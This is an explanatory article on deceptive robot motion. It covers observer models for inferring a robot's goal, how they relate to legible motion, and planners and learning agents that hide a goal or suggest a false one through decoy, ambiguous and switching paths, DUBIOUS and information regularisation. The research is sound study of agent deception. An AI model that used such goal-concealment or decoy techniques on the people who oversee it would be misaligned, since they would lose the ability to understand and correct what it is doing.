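# Deceptive robot motion and its relation to legible motion

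## How an observer infers a robot's goal from its motion

Deceptive robot motion is movement that a robot plans so that an observer does not work out where it is heading until late. This topic in human-robot interaction grew out of research on legible motion, which is meant to show people nearby what a robot is about to do. To plan legible motion, a robot needs a formula that predicts what an observer will conclude from its movement. It can use the same formula to hide its goal or suggest a false one.

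In the standard scene, a robot arm begins to reach for one of two bottles on a table, and a person facing it guesses from only the first part of the reach which bottle it will take. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), the best-known study of the subject, is built around this scene. Both bottles are candidate goals, and the one the arm will take is the actual goal.

Observers can guess a robot arm's goal from its motion because they expect the arm to move efficiently. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action, and people apply it to robots as well as to other agents with goals. When Dragan and colleagues asked novices to draw how a simple on-screen robot would normally move to a goal, all of them drew a straight line. People who watched a real arm swing left at first reasoned similarly that the swing would have been inefficient if the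 arm were reaching for the bottle on the right.

It is less obvious what "efficient" means for a complicated robot. In the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) asked five people how they expected a two-armed robot named HERB to reach for one of two objects, and each described a different movement. One person thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Some exposure to HERB's motion helped. Of 16 people who had first watched it make a direct reach in a different layout, 70 per cent said the direct reach better matched their expectation.

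### The observer model

Let C be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, for instance the length of its path. The observer model, a formula for how likely a watcher thinks each candidate goal G is, then reads:

P(G | motion so far) ∝ exp(−C(so far) − V_G(now) + V_G(start)) · P(G)

C(so far) is the cost of the motion the observer has already seen, and V_G(now) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the robot's current position. Their sum is the lowest possible cost of a complete route to G that begins with the observed motion. V_G(start) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the starting point. The exponent is therefore the negative of the detour's extra cost. It is zero if the robot is still on a best route to G, and it falls further below zero the more effort the robot would have wasted if G were its goal. P(G) is the prior, which is how likely the observer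 thought G was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate goal by the total over all candidates gives probabilities that add up to one.

Dragan derives the exponential by assuming only that the observer expects the robot's cost to average some value. The least biased distribution over trajectories, the one with maximum entropy, then makes a trajectory's probability fall exponentially with its cost. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the observed motion given a goal into the probability of a goal given that motion. Computing the first probability exactly would require summing over every way the robot might finish the reach and comparing the result with the sum over every way it might have gone from the start. That takes too long for an arm with many joints, so Dragan keeps only the lowest-cost trajectory in each sum. This approximation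 is more accurate when the cost is quadratic, as in Dragan's running example of squared velocity added up over time, than when it is path length. Roboticists still use it with path length, as *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does.

C(so far) is the same for every goal, so it scales every candidate's result equally and cancels when each result is divided by the total. This leaves exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now)) · P(G), the form Dragan and Srinivasa use in *Generating Legible Motion* to work out how to improve a trajectory step by step. Since the start is fixed, the observer's inference depends on the robot's motion only through its current position. If a robot goes over to the wrong bottle, turns round and comes back, the observer assigns each goal the same probability at a given point as if the robot had come there directly.

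*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves the corresponding result for goal recognition (computing an agent's goal from its observed actions) in route-finding. An observer can rank the possible goals from the agent's starting point and current location alone, because the cost of the path so far cancels out. In the paper's example, a traveller criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a newspaper and a coffee. A system that has only the entrance and the traveller's current location ranks the boarding gates in the same order as one that tracked every step. A human guard would probably infer something from the wandering, and the fact that the model ignores it affects how long a robot can hide its goal. The cancellation also requires the observer to apply the same cost function to all goals. Dragan's derivation allows a separate cost function for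 each goal, in which case the cost of the path so far remains in the calculation.

In a simple example, the robot starts at (0, 0), its actual goal is at (3, 4), and the other goal is at (−3, 4). Cost is path length, and both goals have equal prior probability. Both are 5 units from the start, so the observer's inference depends only on the remaining distance from the robot to each goal.

| Robot's position | Distance to actual goal | Distance to other goal | Probability of actual goal |
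|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| (1.5, 2), on the direct line | 2.50 | 4.92 | 0.92 |
| (2.5, 2), off the line, away from the other goal | 2.06 | 5.85 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2), straight up the middle | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.50 |
| (10, 2), far out to the side | 7.28 | 13.15 | 0.997 |

Halfway along the direct line, the actual goal has a probability of exp(−2.50) / (exp(−2.50) + exp(−4.92)), or about 0.92. One unit further to the right, at (2.5, 2), the probability rises to about 0.98, even though the robot has left the efficient route. Passing through (2.5, 2) adds only 0.26 units to the trip to the actual goal. It would add 4.05 units to a trip to the other goal, compared with 2.42 for the point on the direct line. The path therefore becomes slightly less efficient for the actual goal but much less efficient for the other one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru,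 Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same model, describes two separate ways a robot can make its actual goal more probable, by looking efficient for that goal or by looking inefficient for all the others.

The exact probabilities are less reliable than their order. If every distance in the layout were doubled, the 0.92 would become 0.99, because the model lowers a goal's probability according to the absolute length of the detour. In the derivation, C includes a constant for how strongly a real person counts a detour against a goal, and this constant must be chosen or fitted to data.

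### Legible and predictable motion

Legible motion lets an observer infer the actual goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, usually the most efficient motion. Earlier robotics research often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished the two in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, pointing out that they involve opposite inferences, from motion to goal for legibility and from goal to motion for predictability. In the layout above, the direct line to (3, 4) is the most predictable path, but it gives an observer little early indication that (3, 4) is the goal.

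The score for legibility is a weighted average, over the whole motion, of the probability that the observer gives to the actual goal:

Legibility = ∫ P(actual goal | motion up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the total duration. The weight T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so earlier correct inferences count for more. At constant speed, the direct line in the example scores about 0.77. A path that bends through (2.5, 2) scores about 0.81 and is 5 per cent longer. A planner that maximises this score therefore exaggerates, bending the path away from the other candidate goals. Dragan remarks that nobody had programmed in this exaggeration, and that exaggeration is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation.

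People infer the goal sooner from legible motion. In the 2013 paper's experiment, which the thesis reports at length, online participants watched a dot, HERB or a human actor reach for one of two objects and stopped the video when they thought they knew which one. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Participants averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The gain was smaller for the human actor, perhaps because people have firm expectations of how a human arm should move and become less confident when it moves differently.

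Exaggerating a motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In the last row of the table, the robot at (10, 2) is further from its goal than when it set out, yet the model gives the actual goal a probability of 0.997. The model's observer considers only two goals, so their probabilities must sum to 1. A person might also suspect that the robot is broken or is reaching for neither bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their optimiser could push a path outwards indefinitely, so they capped the path's cost and called the permitted region a trust region. They then showed 90 people the first half of a reach. Viewers were more confident of the goal with moderate exaggeration than with none or with an extreme amount. Extreme exaggeration increased their suspicion that the robot was heading for neither goal. The formula therefore describes observers only when the motion is fairly ordinary,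 and this limit matters just as much for a robot designed to deceive them.

### What counts as deceptive motion

Dragan and colleagues define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot is heading somewhere other than its actual goal. In the layout above, a robot at (−2.5, 2) would deceive the observer, since the observer model assigns the actual goal a probability of about 0.02 at that point. Planning a whole deceptive path means keeping that probability low from start to finish.

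In earlier work on robot deception, Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* (2011), a robot knocked over markers on the way to one of three hiding places and then hid in another. This fooled a second robot in 75 per cent of 20 runs, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*. The first robot chose among symbolic actions (which markers to topple) and did not shape its trajectory to influence a watcher's guess.

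Roboticists borrowed their categories of deceptive motion from Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception who divided all deception into showing the false (simulation) and hiding the real (dissimulation). *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, by Grant and Henderson, lists the forms of simulation as mimicking, inventing and decoying, and those of dissimulation as masking, repackaging and dazzling. Dragan and colleagues found counterparts in motion for three of the six. In the decoy strategy, which corresponds to Whaley's decoying, the robot's motion makes a decoy goal look likely. The ambiguous strategy keeps several goals about equally likely and corresponds to masking, because the motion loses its distinguishing features. In the switching strategy, the robot alternates between suggesting the actual goal and suggesting a decoy, which dazzles the observer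 with conflicting cues.

The ambiguous strategy is hard to classify as deception. A robot that travels straight up the middle of the layout keeps the observer's probability for each goal at 0.5, and a person who thinks the odds are even believes nothing false. Taken literally, the 2015 definition excludes this case, although the same paper lists the strategy as deceptive. The traditional philosophical definition would also exclude it, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives that definition as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a wider account that includes "negative deception", in which someone loses a true belief or never gets the chance to form one. Motion up the middle fits that description well. Opponents answer that this only keeps a person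 ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga.

Researchers outside philosophy have mostly defined deception broadly. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) counts hiding or withholding information as deception. Wagner and Arkin (2009) are a partial exception. They define deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and an arm moving straight ahead doesn't clearly communicate anything false. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* has the broadest definition, counting any point on a path as deceptive unless the actual goal is strictly the most probable one there. A point where the actual goal is tied for most probable is therefore deceptive. So is the start of every path when the goals have equal priors, even if the robot isn't hiding its goal. This is too broad as a definition of deception, but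 it is convenient for measuring how much of a route the observer spends unable to identify the goal. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still counts ambiguity as deception, offering "ambiguity deception" alongside "exaggeration deception". When the false goal moves, its ambiguous agent follows the shifting line midway between the two goals.

When Dragan and colleagues showed people a robot moving straight between two goals, many were unsure, as the model predicts, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one of them. Those who picked the wrong goal acquired a false belief, even though the motion favoured neither. Others must have been right by luck, a possibility that Masters and Sardina also allow for. So the same trajectory can deceive one viewer in the strict sense and leave another uninformed, and the planner cannot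 control which. The field therefore uses "deceptive motion" in the broad sense of motion planned so that an observer does not infer the actual goal until late. Inducing a false belief is one way to achieve this.

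## Planning deceptive motion with the legibility model

To plan deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues kept the observer model they had used for legible motion and changed only the quantity that the planner optimises. Write P_t(G) for the probability that the observer gives to goal G after watching the motion up to time t. The basic deceptive planner makes this integral as small as possible:

∫ P_t(actual goal) dt

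A path has a small integral if the observer assigns the actual goal a low probability for most of the motion. The legibility score adds up the same probability but gives early moments more weight. The deceptive objective weights every moment equally, so a second of false belief near the end counts as much as one at the start.

Each of the three strategies has its own objective:

- Decoy strategy: maximise ∫ P_t(decoy goal) dt
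- Ambiguous strategy: minimise ∫ |P_t(actual goal) − P_t(other goal)| dt
- Switching strategy: maximise ∫ P_t(σ(t)) dt

In the switching objective, σ(t) specifies which goal the motion should suggest at each moment. Dragan and colleagues divided the motion into quarters and alternated between the two goals, starting with the false one and ending with the actual one. The motion is therefore meant to suggest the actual goal half the time. A different σ(t) would give a different path.

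The strategies came from six novices who drew deceptive paths for an on-screen robot. They exaggerated the motion towards a decoy in 67 per cent of cases, switched between goals in 14 per cent and stayed ambiguous in about 5 per cent. A possible reason for this preference is that, in the model, the decoy path keeps the probability of the actual goal low for most of the motion, while that probability stays near 0.5 along the ambiguous path and repeatedly rises along the switching path. Experiments are needed to test whether real observers respond in the same way.

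### From the predictable path to a deceptive one

The planner stores a trajectory as a fixed number of waypoints, equally spaced in time. For an arm, each waypoint is a list of joint angles. The planner keeps the start and end fixed and adjusts the waypoints between them by functional gradient descent, changing the whole trajectory a little at a time in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.

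Planning begins with the predictable trajectory, which minimizes the cost C. This cost is squared velocity summed over time, so for a simple on-screen robot the trajectory is a straight line at constant speed.

The planner then works out how a small shift of each waypoint would change the observer's inference. Dragan and Srinivasa had already derived this for legible motion. With two goals, their expression simplifies to:

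change in P(actual) per unit of shift = P(actual) · P(other) · (∇V_other − ∇V_actual)

∇V_G is the rate at which the remaining cost of reaching G rises as the waypoint moves. A legible planner shifts the waypoint in the direction of this expression, and a deceptive planner shifts it the opposite way. With the squared-velocity cost, the direction is parallel to the line joining the two goals at every waypoint, so the deceptive planner pushes the whole path sideways, from the actual goal's side towards the decoy's.

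The size of the push depends on the product of the two probabilities. This product is largest, at 0.25, when the observer is undecided, and close to zero when the observer is nearly certain. On the direct line in the layout from the previous section, it falls from 0.25 at the start to about 0.07 halfway. The planner can therefore influence the observer most while the observer is still unsure, and very little near the goal.

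If every waypoint moved independently, the path would become jagged. The update prevents this:

new trajectory = old trajectory − (1/η) · M⁻¹ · gradient

A larger η gives a smaller step. M is the matrix of second derivatives of C. Multiplying by its inverse spreads a change at one waypoint along the rest of the path, so the trajectory bends smoothly.

To keep the robot away from obstacles, Dragan and colleagues set a threshold on a term from CHOMP, an established trajectory optimiser. The term grows as the robot gets close to an obstacle. When a step would exceed the threshold, the planner treats the limit as a flat boundary near the current trajectory. It removes the part of the step that would cross the boundary and corrects for any amount by which the trajectory is already over it. Dragan and Srinivasa had worked out this procedure for the trust region, which caps the cost of a legible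 path.

The planner repeats these steps, recalculating the observer's probabilities each time. When Dragan and colleagues applied it to the seven-joint right arm of a two-armed robot, planning took under a second, as it did for the predictable motion. The method can be this fast because the squared-velocity cost gives V_G as a simple formula, so the planner does not have to search for the best route to every goal from every waypoint. The formula would not hold if C included obstacles, so the modelled observer ignores them. As a result, the model counts a swerve round a box as evidence about the goal, although a person who could see the box would probably discount it.

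Gradient descent stops at a path that no small change would improve, though a very different path might be better. The smoothing also rules out some good deceptive paths. A professional animator whom Dragan and colleagues consulted had the robot slide sideways until it was lined up with the decoy, then head straight for it. The planner cannot produce such a sharp corner, nor can it pause as if in doubt or circle a decoy as if hovering over it.

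The objective also does nothing to stop the path from becoming absurd. For legible motion with two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the sideways push never falls to zero at any finite distance, which is why they needed the trust region. Reversing the sign only changes the direction of the push, so a deceptive path can keep growing outwards past the decoy. The constraint that Dragan and colleagues describe for deceptive motion limits the obstacle term, not the cost of the path. A human opponent might notice the exaggeration. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to deceive an observer with their own arms, one refused to exaggerate because it would make an opponent in a game suspicious.

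### Where the symmetry between legible and deceptive motion fails

With two goals, the observer's probabilities add up to 1, so minimising the actual goal's probability is the same as maximising the decoy's. Deceiving an observer about one goal then means moving legibly towards the other. In the earlier layout, with the actual goal at (3, 4) and a decoy at (−3, 4), the model gives the actual goal a probability of 0.98 at (2.5, 2) and about 0.02 at the mirrored point, (−2.5, 2). A legible reach for the left-hand goal and a deceptive reach for the right-hand one can begin with the same movement.

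A deceptive path still has to arrive at the actual goal, so it cannot mirror the legible path all the way to the end. The legible path through (2.5, 2) is only 5 per cent longer than the direct line, but the deceptive path through (−2.5, 2) has to come back across and is 81 per cent longer. The legible path has a legibility score of 0.81. Its exact mirror image would end at the decoy and score 0.19 for the actual goal, but the deceptive path scores 0.26 because its return reveals the goal.

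A legible robot has no such conflict, since getting closer to its goal usually makes the goal clearer. A deceptive planner needs something extra to make the robot arrive. In the optimiser described above, the fixed endpoint does this. Planners that choose one move at a time have no fixed endpoint, and Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, set out an existing solution for them. The cost of being at a given point is

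1 + P(actual goal) − P(likeliest other goal)

This cost is lowest when the observer is certain of a wrong goal, so a robot that minimised only this cost could stay at the decoy indefinitely. The formulation therefore requires the robot to have the highest possible chance of eventually reaching its actual goal. The robot may still loiter wherever doing so does not increase the cost, so a second optimisation must find the quickest of the equally deceptive plans.

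*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* uses a cost function with one term for progress towards the actual goal and another for deception, each with its own weight. The robot looks only a few steps ahead, picks among the possible short moves at random with a strong preference for low-cost ones, and then plans again. An operator can change the weights while the robot is moving, for instance to reduce deception when time is running out.

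Suttle and colleagues mainly studied an observer who can interfere, for example by closing off part of a map. The observer chooses the blockage they expect to hinder the robot most, based on what they believe about its goal. The robot therefore prefers motion that gives the observer little help in choosing, so that the blockage does little harm. The observer doesn't have to hold any particular false belief. In simulated grid worlds, this approach produced more efficient routes than ordinary deceptive planning or planning for the worst case, provided that the observer intervened during the period when deception mattered most.

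#### Choosing a decoy

With three or more goals, the planner also has to choose which wrong goal to suggest. Suppose the layout has a third goal at (0, 5), between the other two and just as far from the start. If the robot uses this middle goal as the decoy, then halfway there, at (0, 2.5), the model gives the decoy a probability of 0.54 and the actual goal 0.23, and the complete path is 17 per cent longer than the direct one. If the robot heads for the left-hand goal instead, then halfway there, at (−1.5, 2), the decoy has a probability of 0.66 and the actual goal 0.06, but the path is 48 per cent longer. The middle goal therefore allows a shorter path but is a less convincing decoy. Exaggerating the motion towards it does not help much, because bending the path away from one neighbouring goal brings it closer to the other. This is also why the most legible path to a middle goal is the predictable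 one, as Dragan and Srinivasa found.

With two goals, minimising the probability of the actual goal is the same as maximising the probability of the decoy. Adding a third goal also makes these objectives different. At (−2.5, 2), the observer assigns a probability of 0.02 to the actual goal and 0.85 to the left-hand decoy. At (−1.5, 3.5), the actual goal is nearly as unlikely, at 0.03, but the left-hand decoy has a probability of 0.61 and the middle one 0.36. A planner that only minimises the probability of the actual goal would score these positions almost equally, while one that maximises the probability of a particular decoy would score them differently.

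The formula from Suttle and colleagues always uses whichever wrong goal is most likely at the time as the decoy, so the decoy need not be chosen in advance and can change along the way. Some novices in the drawing study switched decoys unprompted when they had three goals, suggesting one wrong goal, then the other, before moving to the actual one. Dragan and colleagues counted the choice of decoy as an advantage of deception over legibility, but said that finding the best one quickly remained a challenge.

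The ambiguous strategy needs a similar decision. Keeping the two most likely goals equally probable can still let the observer rule out all the others. Dragan and colleagues suggested maximising the entropy of the observer's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every goal is equally likely.

#### Why easy legibility makes deception expensive

Dragan and colleagues remark that, with two goals, deception requires more extra energy in scenes where legibility is easy. Legibility is easy when the goals lie in very different directions, because the direct path already reveals the goal. To hide the goal, the robot has to move far from that path. The table shows this for three layouts in which both goals are 5 units from the start, using path length as a proxy for energy.

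| Positions of the two goals | Probability of actual goal halfway along the direct line | Extra length if the robot first goes 2.5 units up the middle | Extra length if it first goes halfway to the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 4.8) and (−1.4, 4.8) | 0.67 | 4% | 14% |
| (3, 4) and (−3, 4) | 0.92 | 17% | 48% |
| (4, 3) and (−4, 3) | 0.98 | 31% | 74% |

The remark is true of the extra distance a whole manoeuvre takes, but not of the extra distance needed to create a false belief at a single moment. If the actual goal is D units further away than the decoy at some point on the path, the model makes the decoy e^D times as likely as the actual goal. The distance already travelled plus the distance to the decoy is at least 5 units, so the distance travelled plus the distance to the actual goal is at least 5 + D. A given degree of false belief therefore adds at least D units to the path in any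 of these layouts, and exactly D if the robot goes straight towards the decoy before turning straight to the actual goal. Spacing matters because it limits how strong the false belief can become. In the narrowest layout, D cannot exceed 2.8, the distance between the goals, so the probability of the actual goal cannot fall below about 0.06.

Deception is therefore less efficient but very convincing when the goals are far apart. In a simulation by Yammanuru and colleagues with goals in opposite directions, the straight path had a legibility score of 0.676, the highest of any straight path they tested. A path towards a decoy scored 0.234, and for several steps in the middle the observer model assigned the decoy a probability close to 1.

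### Planning for friendly and hostile observers at once

Researchers in task planning, rather than motion planning, noticed the same symmetry. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, calls hiding a goal the inverse of legibility and hiding a plan the inverse of predictability. If hiding and revealing are inverses, a single planner ought to be able to inform one observer and mislead another with the same motion.

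Yammanuru and colleagues presented a planner of this kind, called DUBIOUS, in February 2026. They define illegibility as the time-weighted average of 1 − P(actual goal), so a path's legibility and illegibility always sum to 1. Each observer sees only part of the scene and has a motive between −1 (fully hostile) and 1 (fully friendly). The ideal path maximises the sum of its legibility to friendly observers and its illegibility to hostile ones, weighted by the size of each observer's motive. Each score covers only the part of the path that the observer can see.

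Gradient descent does not work on this problem because the cost function is not differentiable. DUBIOUS instead uses an optimiser called STOMP, which generates 100 randomly disturbed versions of the current path and shifts the path towards those with lower values of this function. It does this 1,000 times, starting from a straight line. The user chooses whether DUBIOUS makes a decoy look likely while the robot is in hostile observers' view or keeps the robot out of their view as far as possible. Yammanuru and colleagues call the second setting "ambiguous", although staying out of view differs from moving up the middle in plain sight.

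In one test, a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views of the area in front of the goals.

| Path | Legibility to friendly observer | Legibility to hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| DUBIOUS, decoy setting | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| DUBIOUS, avoidance setting | 0.540 | 0 |

Both settings beat the straight line for both observers, but the hostile score of zero depends on a convention that an observer who has seen nothing gives every goal a probability of zero. A real observer who knew the candidate goals could still guess and would sometimes be right. The hostile score of 0.294 is not evidence that the observer believed in the decoy, because the score for how strongly that observer favoured the decoy was only 0.021, compared with 0.057 for the straight line, which spent longer in the hostile view. The planned path seems to have worked mainly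 by giving the hostile observer little to see.

When one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, the planner has far fewer options, since anything the robot reveals in the shared area reaches both. Yammanuru and colleagues tested a friendly observer with a motive of 1 inside the view of a mildly hostile one with a motive of −0.25. Compared with the straight line, the planned path lowered legibility to the hostile observer from 0.442 to 0.400, but it also lowered legibility to the friendly observer from 0.431 to 0.390. Putting the published scores into the weighted sum gives 0.57 for the straight line and 0.54 for the planned path, so the planned path did worse overall, possibly because the optimiser uses a different cost, which rewards belief in the decoy instead of illegibility. With a fully hostile observer inside the view of a mildly friendly one, both scores fell again, to 0.368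 for the hostile observer and 0.369 for the friendly one, but the weighted sum rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

None of this work involved human subjects. The same observer model guided the planning and scored the results, so the results show that the optimiser can influence the model, but not whether it can influence people. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because the legible paths became more extreme as STOMP ran, and Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers had lost confidence when they watched paths like that.

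#### Observers with different sensors

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method for planning a robot's actions when the observer has imperfect sensors. The observer might notice that the robot has picked up a block without seeing which one. After each action, the observer keeps a list of every situation that fits the observations so far. To hide its goal, the robot looks for a plan that achieves it and leaves the final list consistent with at least k candidate goals. To be legible, it looks for a plan that leaves the final list consistent with at most j.

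The same search algorithm finds both deceptive and legible plans. It estimates how far the robot is from its actual goal and how far the observer's list of possible goals is from including the other goals it should contain. For a legible plan, the search also favours keeping the remaining goals off the list. The team demonstrated both kinds of plan on a robot that had to add sugar to a cup while a person tried to tell whether the ingredient was sugar or salt. In the deceptive plan, the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir, then poured sugar from an unlabelled container. In the legible plan, it asked the person to pass the labelled sugar.

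This kind of hiding does not rely on the observer expecting efficient behaviour. It can also outlast the task. An arm that picks up a bottle in full view has revealed its goal by then, but a person who never saw which container held the sugar may never find out. In a standard block-stacking problem, plans that hid the goal averaged 9.3 observed steps, compared with 6.9 for legible plans, because they included actions that only wasted time. The planner failed to find a legible plan in 3 of 15 block-stacking problems, since a robot cannot make its goal clear through sensors that are too coarse to show it. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the hiding works only if the observer has no access to the planning process, and they suggest adding random noise to the search as a defence.

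The same team's *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) then combines both observers in one problem. A truck has to deliver two of four packages, and each of two factories, A and B, holds two of them. Only the friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from. If the truck takes both packages from factory A, the friendly observer knows which two they are, while the hostile observer still has to consider all six possible pairs. If it takes one from each factory, neither observer can identify them. When all candidate goals are equally likely and the observers are rational, a plan that leaves the hostile observer with at least k goals and the friendly one with at most j guarantees that the hostile observer is right with probability at most 1/k and the friendly one with probability at least 1/j.

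The guarantee depends on the robot knowing what each observer can sense and on the two observers having different sensors. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise states that a robot can hide its goal effectively only if it models the adversary's sensors and the adversary's beliefs about it. Motion planners make a similar assumption when they treat the observer's cost function as known.

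#### Hiding a goal without an observer model

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without an observer model altogether. Their agent learns by trial and error to maximise

expected reward + β · I(action; goal | state)

The second term is mutual information, which measures how much someone who knows the agent's position would learn about its goal from its next action. The agent gets extra reward for revealing its goal if β is positive and for hiding it if β is negative.

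In a five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner, the agent with a positive β moved towards the correct side on its first step. With a negative β, it went straight up as far as it could before turning, which hid the goal without losing any reward. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, which had to work out the correct corner by watching the first. The second agent took about 30 per cent longer to get there when the first was hiding its goal than when it was sharing it.

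In another game, the first agent had to travel further to hide its goal. It could take a nearby key that opened only the correct door, or a more distant master key that opened both doors. When β was zero or positive, it never took the master key, and the second agent reached the correct door first or at the same time in almost every round. With a negative β, the first agent learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and the second agent's success rate fell to well under half.

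Making β negative produces the ambiguous strategy, but never a consistent decoy strategy. Mutual information measures what an observer who knows the agent's habits could learn. An agent that always went left when its goal was on the right would be as informative to such an observer as one that always went right, so a negative β penalises both equally. In their objectives, Dragan and colleagues assume a naive observer who expects efficient motion, not deception. With two goals, their decoy strategy is the best way to mislead that observer, but anyone who knows that the robot always uses it can infer the actual goal from its first movement.

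## How long a robot can hide its goal, and what it costs

An observer who can see a robot the whole time will learn its goal by the time it stops there, so deception can only delay the discovery. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina worked out how far a robot crossing a map can postpone it, and how much extra travel this takes. Their example is a convoy driving a VIP to one of five places while an enemy watches, ready to send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear.

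### The last deceptive point

Under Masters and Sardina's broad definition, a step is truthful if the observer considers the actual goal strictly more probable than any other at that point, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a path, so every step after it is truthful. Earlier steps can also be truthful if the observer guesses right for a while and then changes their mind.

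Counting steps is a poor way to compare two paths. Suppose that on one path the last deceptive point comes after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and on another it comes after 203 steps, with 10 to go. The longer path hides the goal for more steps, but the shorter one brings the convoy much closer before the enemy can act. Counting steps would also reward a robot for circling a decoy all day. Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion, which ignores how far the robot has travelled and looks only at how much nearer it is to its goal:

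path completion = (lowest cost from start to actual goal) − (lowest cost from current position to actual goal)

In the running example, the actual goal is at (3, 4) and the decoy is at (−3, 4). A robot at (0, 2) is 3.61 units from the actual goal, down from 5 at the start, so its path completion is 1.39. At the decoy, it is 6 units from the actual goal, so its path completion is −1.

### The radius around the actual goal

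Close enough to the actual goal, every step is truthful, whatever route the robot took. To find out how close, let a be the lowest cost from the start to the actual goal, b the lowest cost from the start to the decoy, and c the lowest cost between the two goals. At some point on the map, let x be the remaining cost to the actual goal and y the remaining cost to the decoy. If the observer thought both goals equally likely at the start, the point is deceptive when

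y − b ≤ x − a

That is, the robot has come at least as much closer to the decoy as to the actual goal. Travelling from one goal to the other through this point cannot be cheaper than the best route between them, so x + y ≥ c. Combining the two inequalities gives

x ≥ (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina use the term "radius of maximum probability" for the shortest distance from the actual goal at which a step can still be deceptive. They find it by locating the tipping point on the best route between the actual goal and the decoy. If there are several decoys, they use the smallest of the resulting values. On a map divided into cells, there may be no cell exactly at the tipping point, so the robot has to use one slightly further out.

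In the example, the radius is (6 + 5 − 5) / 2 = 3, so the robot can make at most 2 of its 5 units of progress before its motion reveals the goal. It reaches that limit by going straight up the midline to (0, 4), then across to the goal. This path is 7 units long instead of 5.

The result uses only the order of the goals' probabilities, not their exact values, but it assumes equal priors. If the observer initially thought the decoy was three times as likely as the actual goal, the radius in the example would shrink to about 2.45.

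A decoy close to the actual goal makes the radius small. Suppose there is a third candidate goal at (0, 5), as in one of the earlier layouts. The radius falls to 1.58, and a robot that heads for the point midway between (0, 5) and (3, 4) can make 3.42 units of progress before revealing its goal. Its full path is 26 per cent longer than the direct one, compared with 40 per cent for the path up the midline. The extra candidate lets the robot hide its goal for longer with a shorter detour, although, as before, a nearby decoy is less convincing. If a decoy lies directly behind the actual goal, the radius is zero and the robot reveals its goal only by stopping.

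A robot can even hide its goal without travelling farther. On a grid of streets where the robot can only move up or sideways, both goals in the original example are 7 blocks away. Going four blocks up and then three across is a shortest route, and it hides the goal for the first four blocks.

### Four routes to the radius

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive path. Each path passes through a target point, the deceptive point where the best route between the two goals meets the edge of the radius. In the example, this point is (0, 4).

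- Via the decoy: the robot takes the best route to the decoy and then the best route to the actual goal.
- Direct: it takes the best route to the target point and then to the actual goal.
- Weighted: it also aims for the target point, but the search treats places nearer to the actual goal than to the decoy as further away than they are. The path therefore leans towards the decoy's side.
- Pruned: the search discards every truthful place before the target point and picks the cheapest path through what is left.

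In the open layout of the example, the last three strategies give the same 7-unit path, while the path via the decoy is 11 units long. Obstacles make these paths differ, so Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems from video-game maps, adding three candidate goals at random to each. They checked every path at six points, from 10 to 99 per cent of the way to the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Paths deceptive halfway to the radius | Paths deceptive 99% of the way to the radius |
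|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Weighted | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The paths via the decoy and the pruned paths were deceptive at every checkpoint, but the path cost was 74 per cent above the optimum via the decoy and only 15 per cent above it with pruning. The pruned paths took about 700 times as long to compute as the direct route, because the program worked out the probabilities at each place during the search. A planner could instead calculate them once for the whole map.

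Pruning's perfect score is weak evidence about human observers because nearly the same observer model guided the search and scored the paths, as with DUBIOUS.

By this definition, 78 per cent of ordinary optimal paths also count as deceptive at the first checkpoint, and 40 per cent at the halfway one. The first part of a robot's route to one place is often also the first part of its route to others. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, define deception more strictly. They count an action as truthful if it could be the next step of an optimal plan for the actual goal, so an optimal plan contains no deceptive actions. They argue that an observer who still considers the actual goal possible is confused but not deceived.

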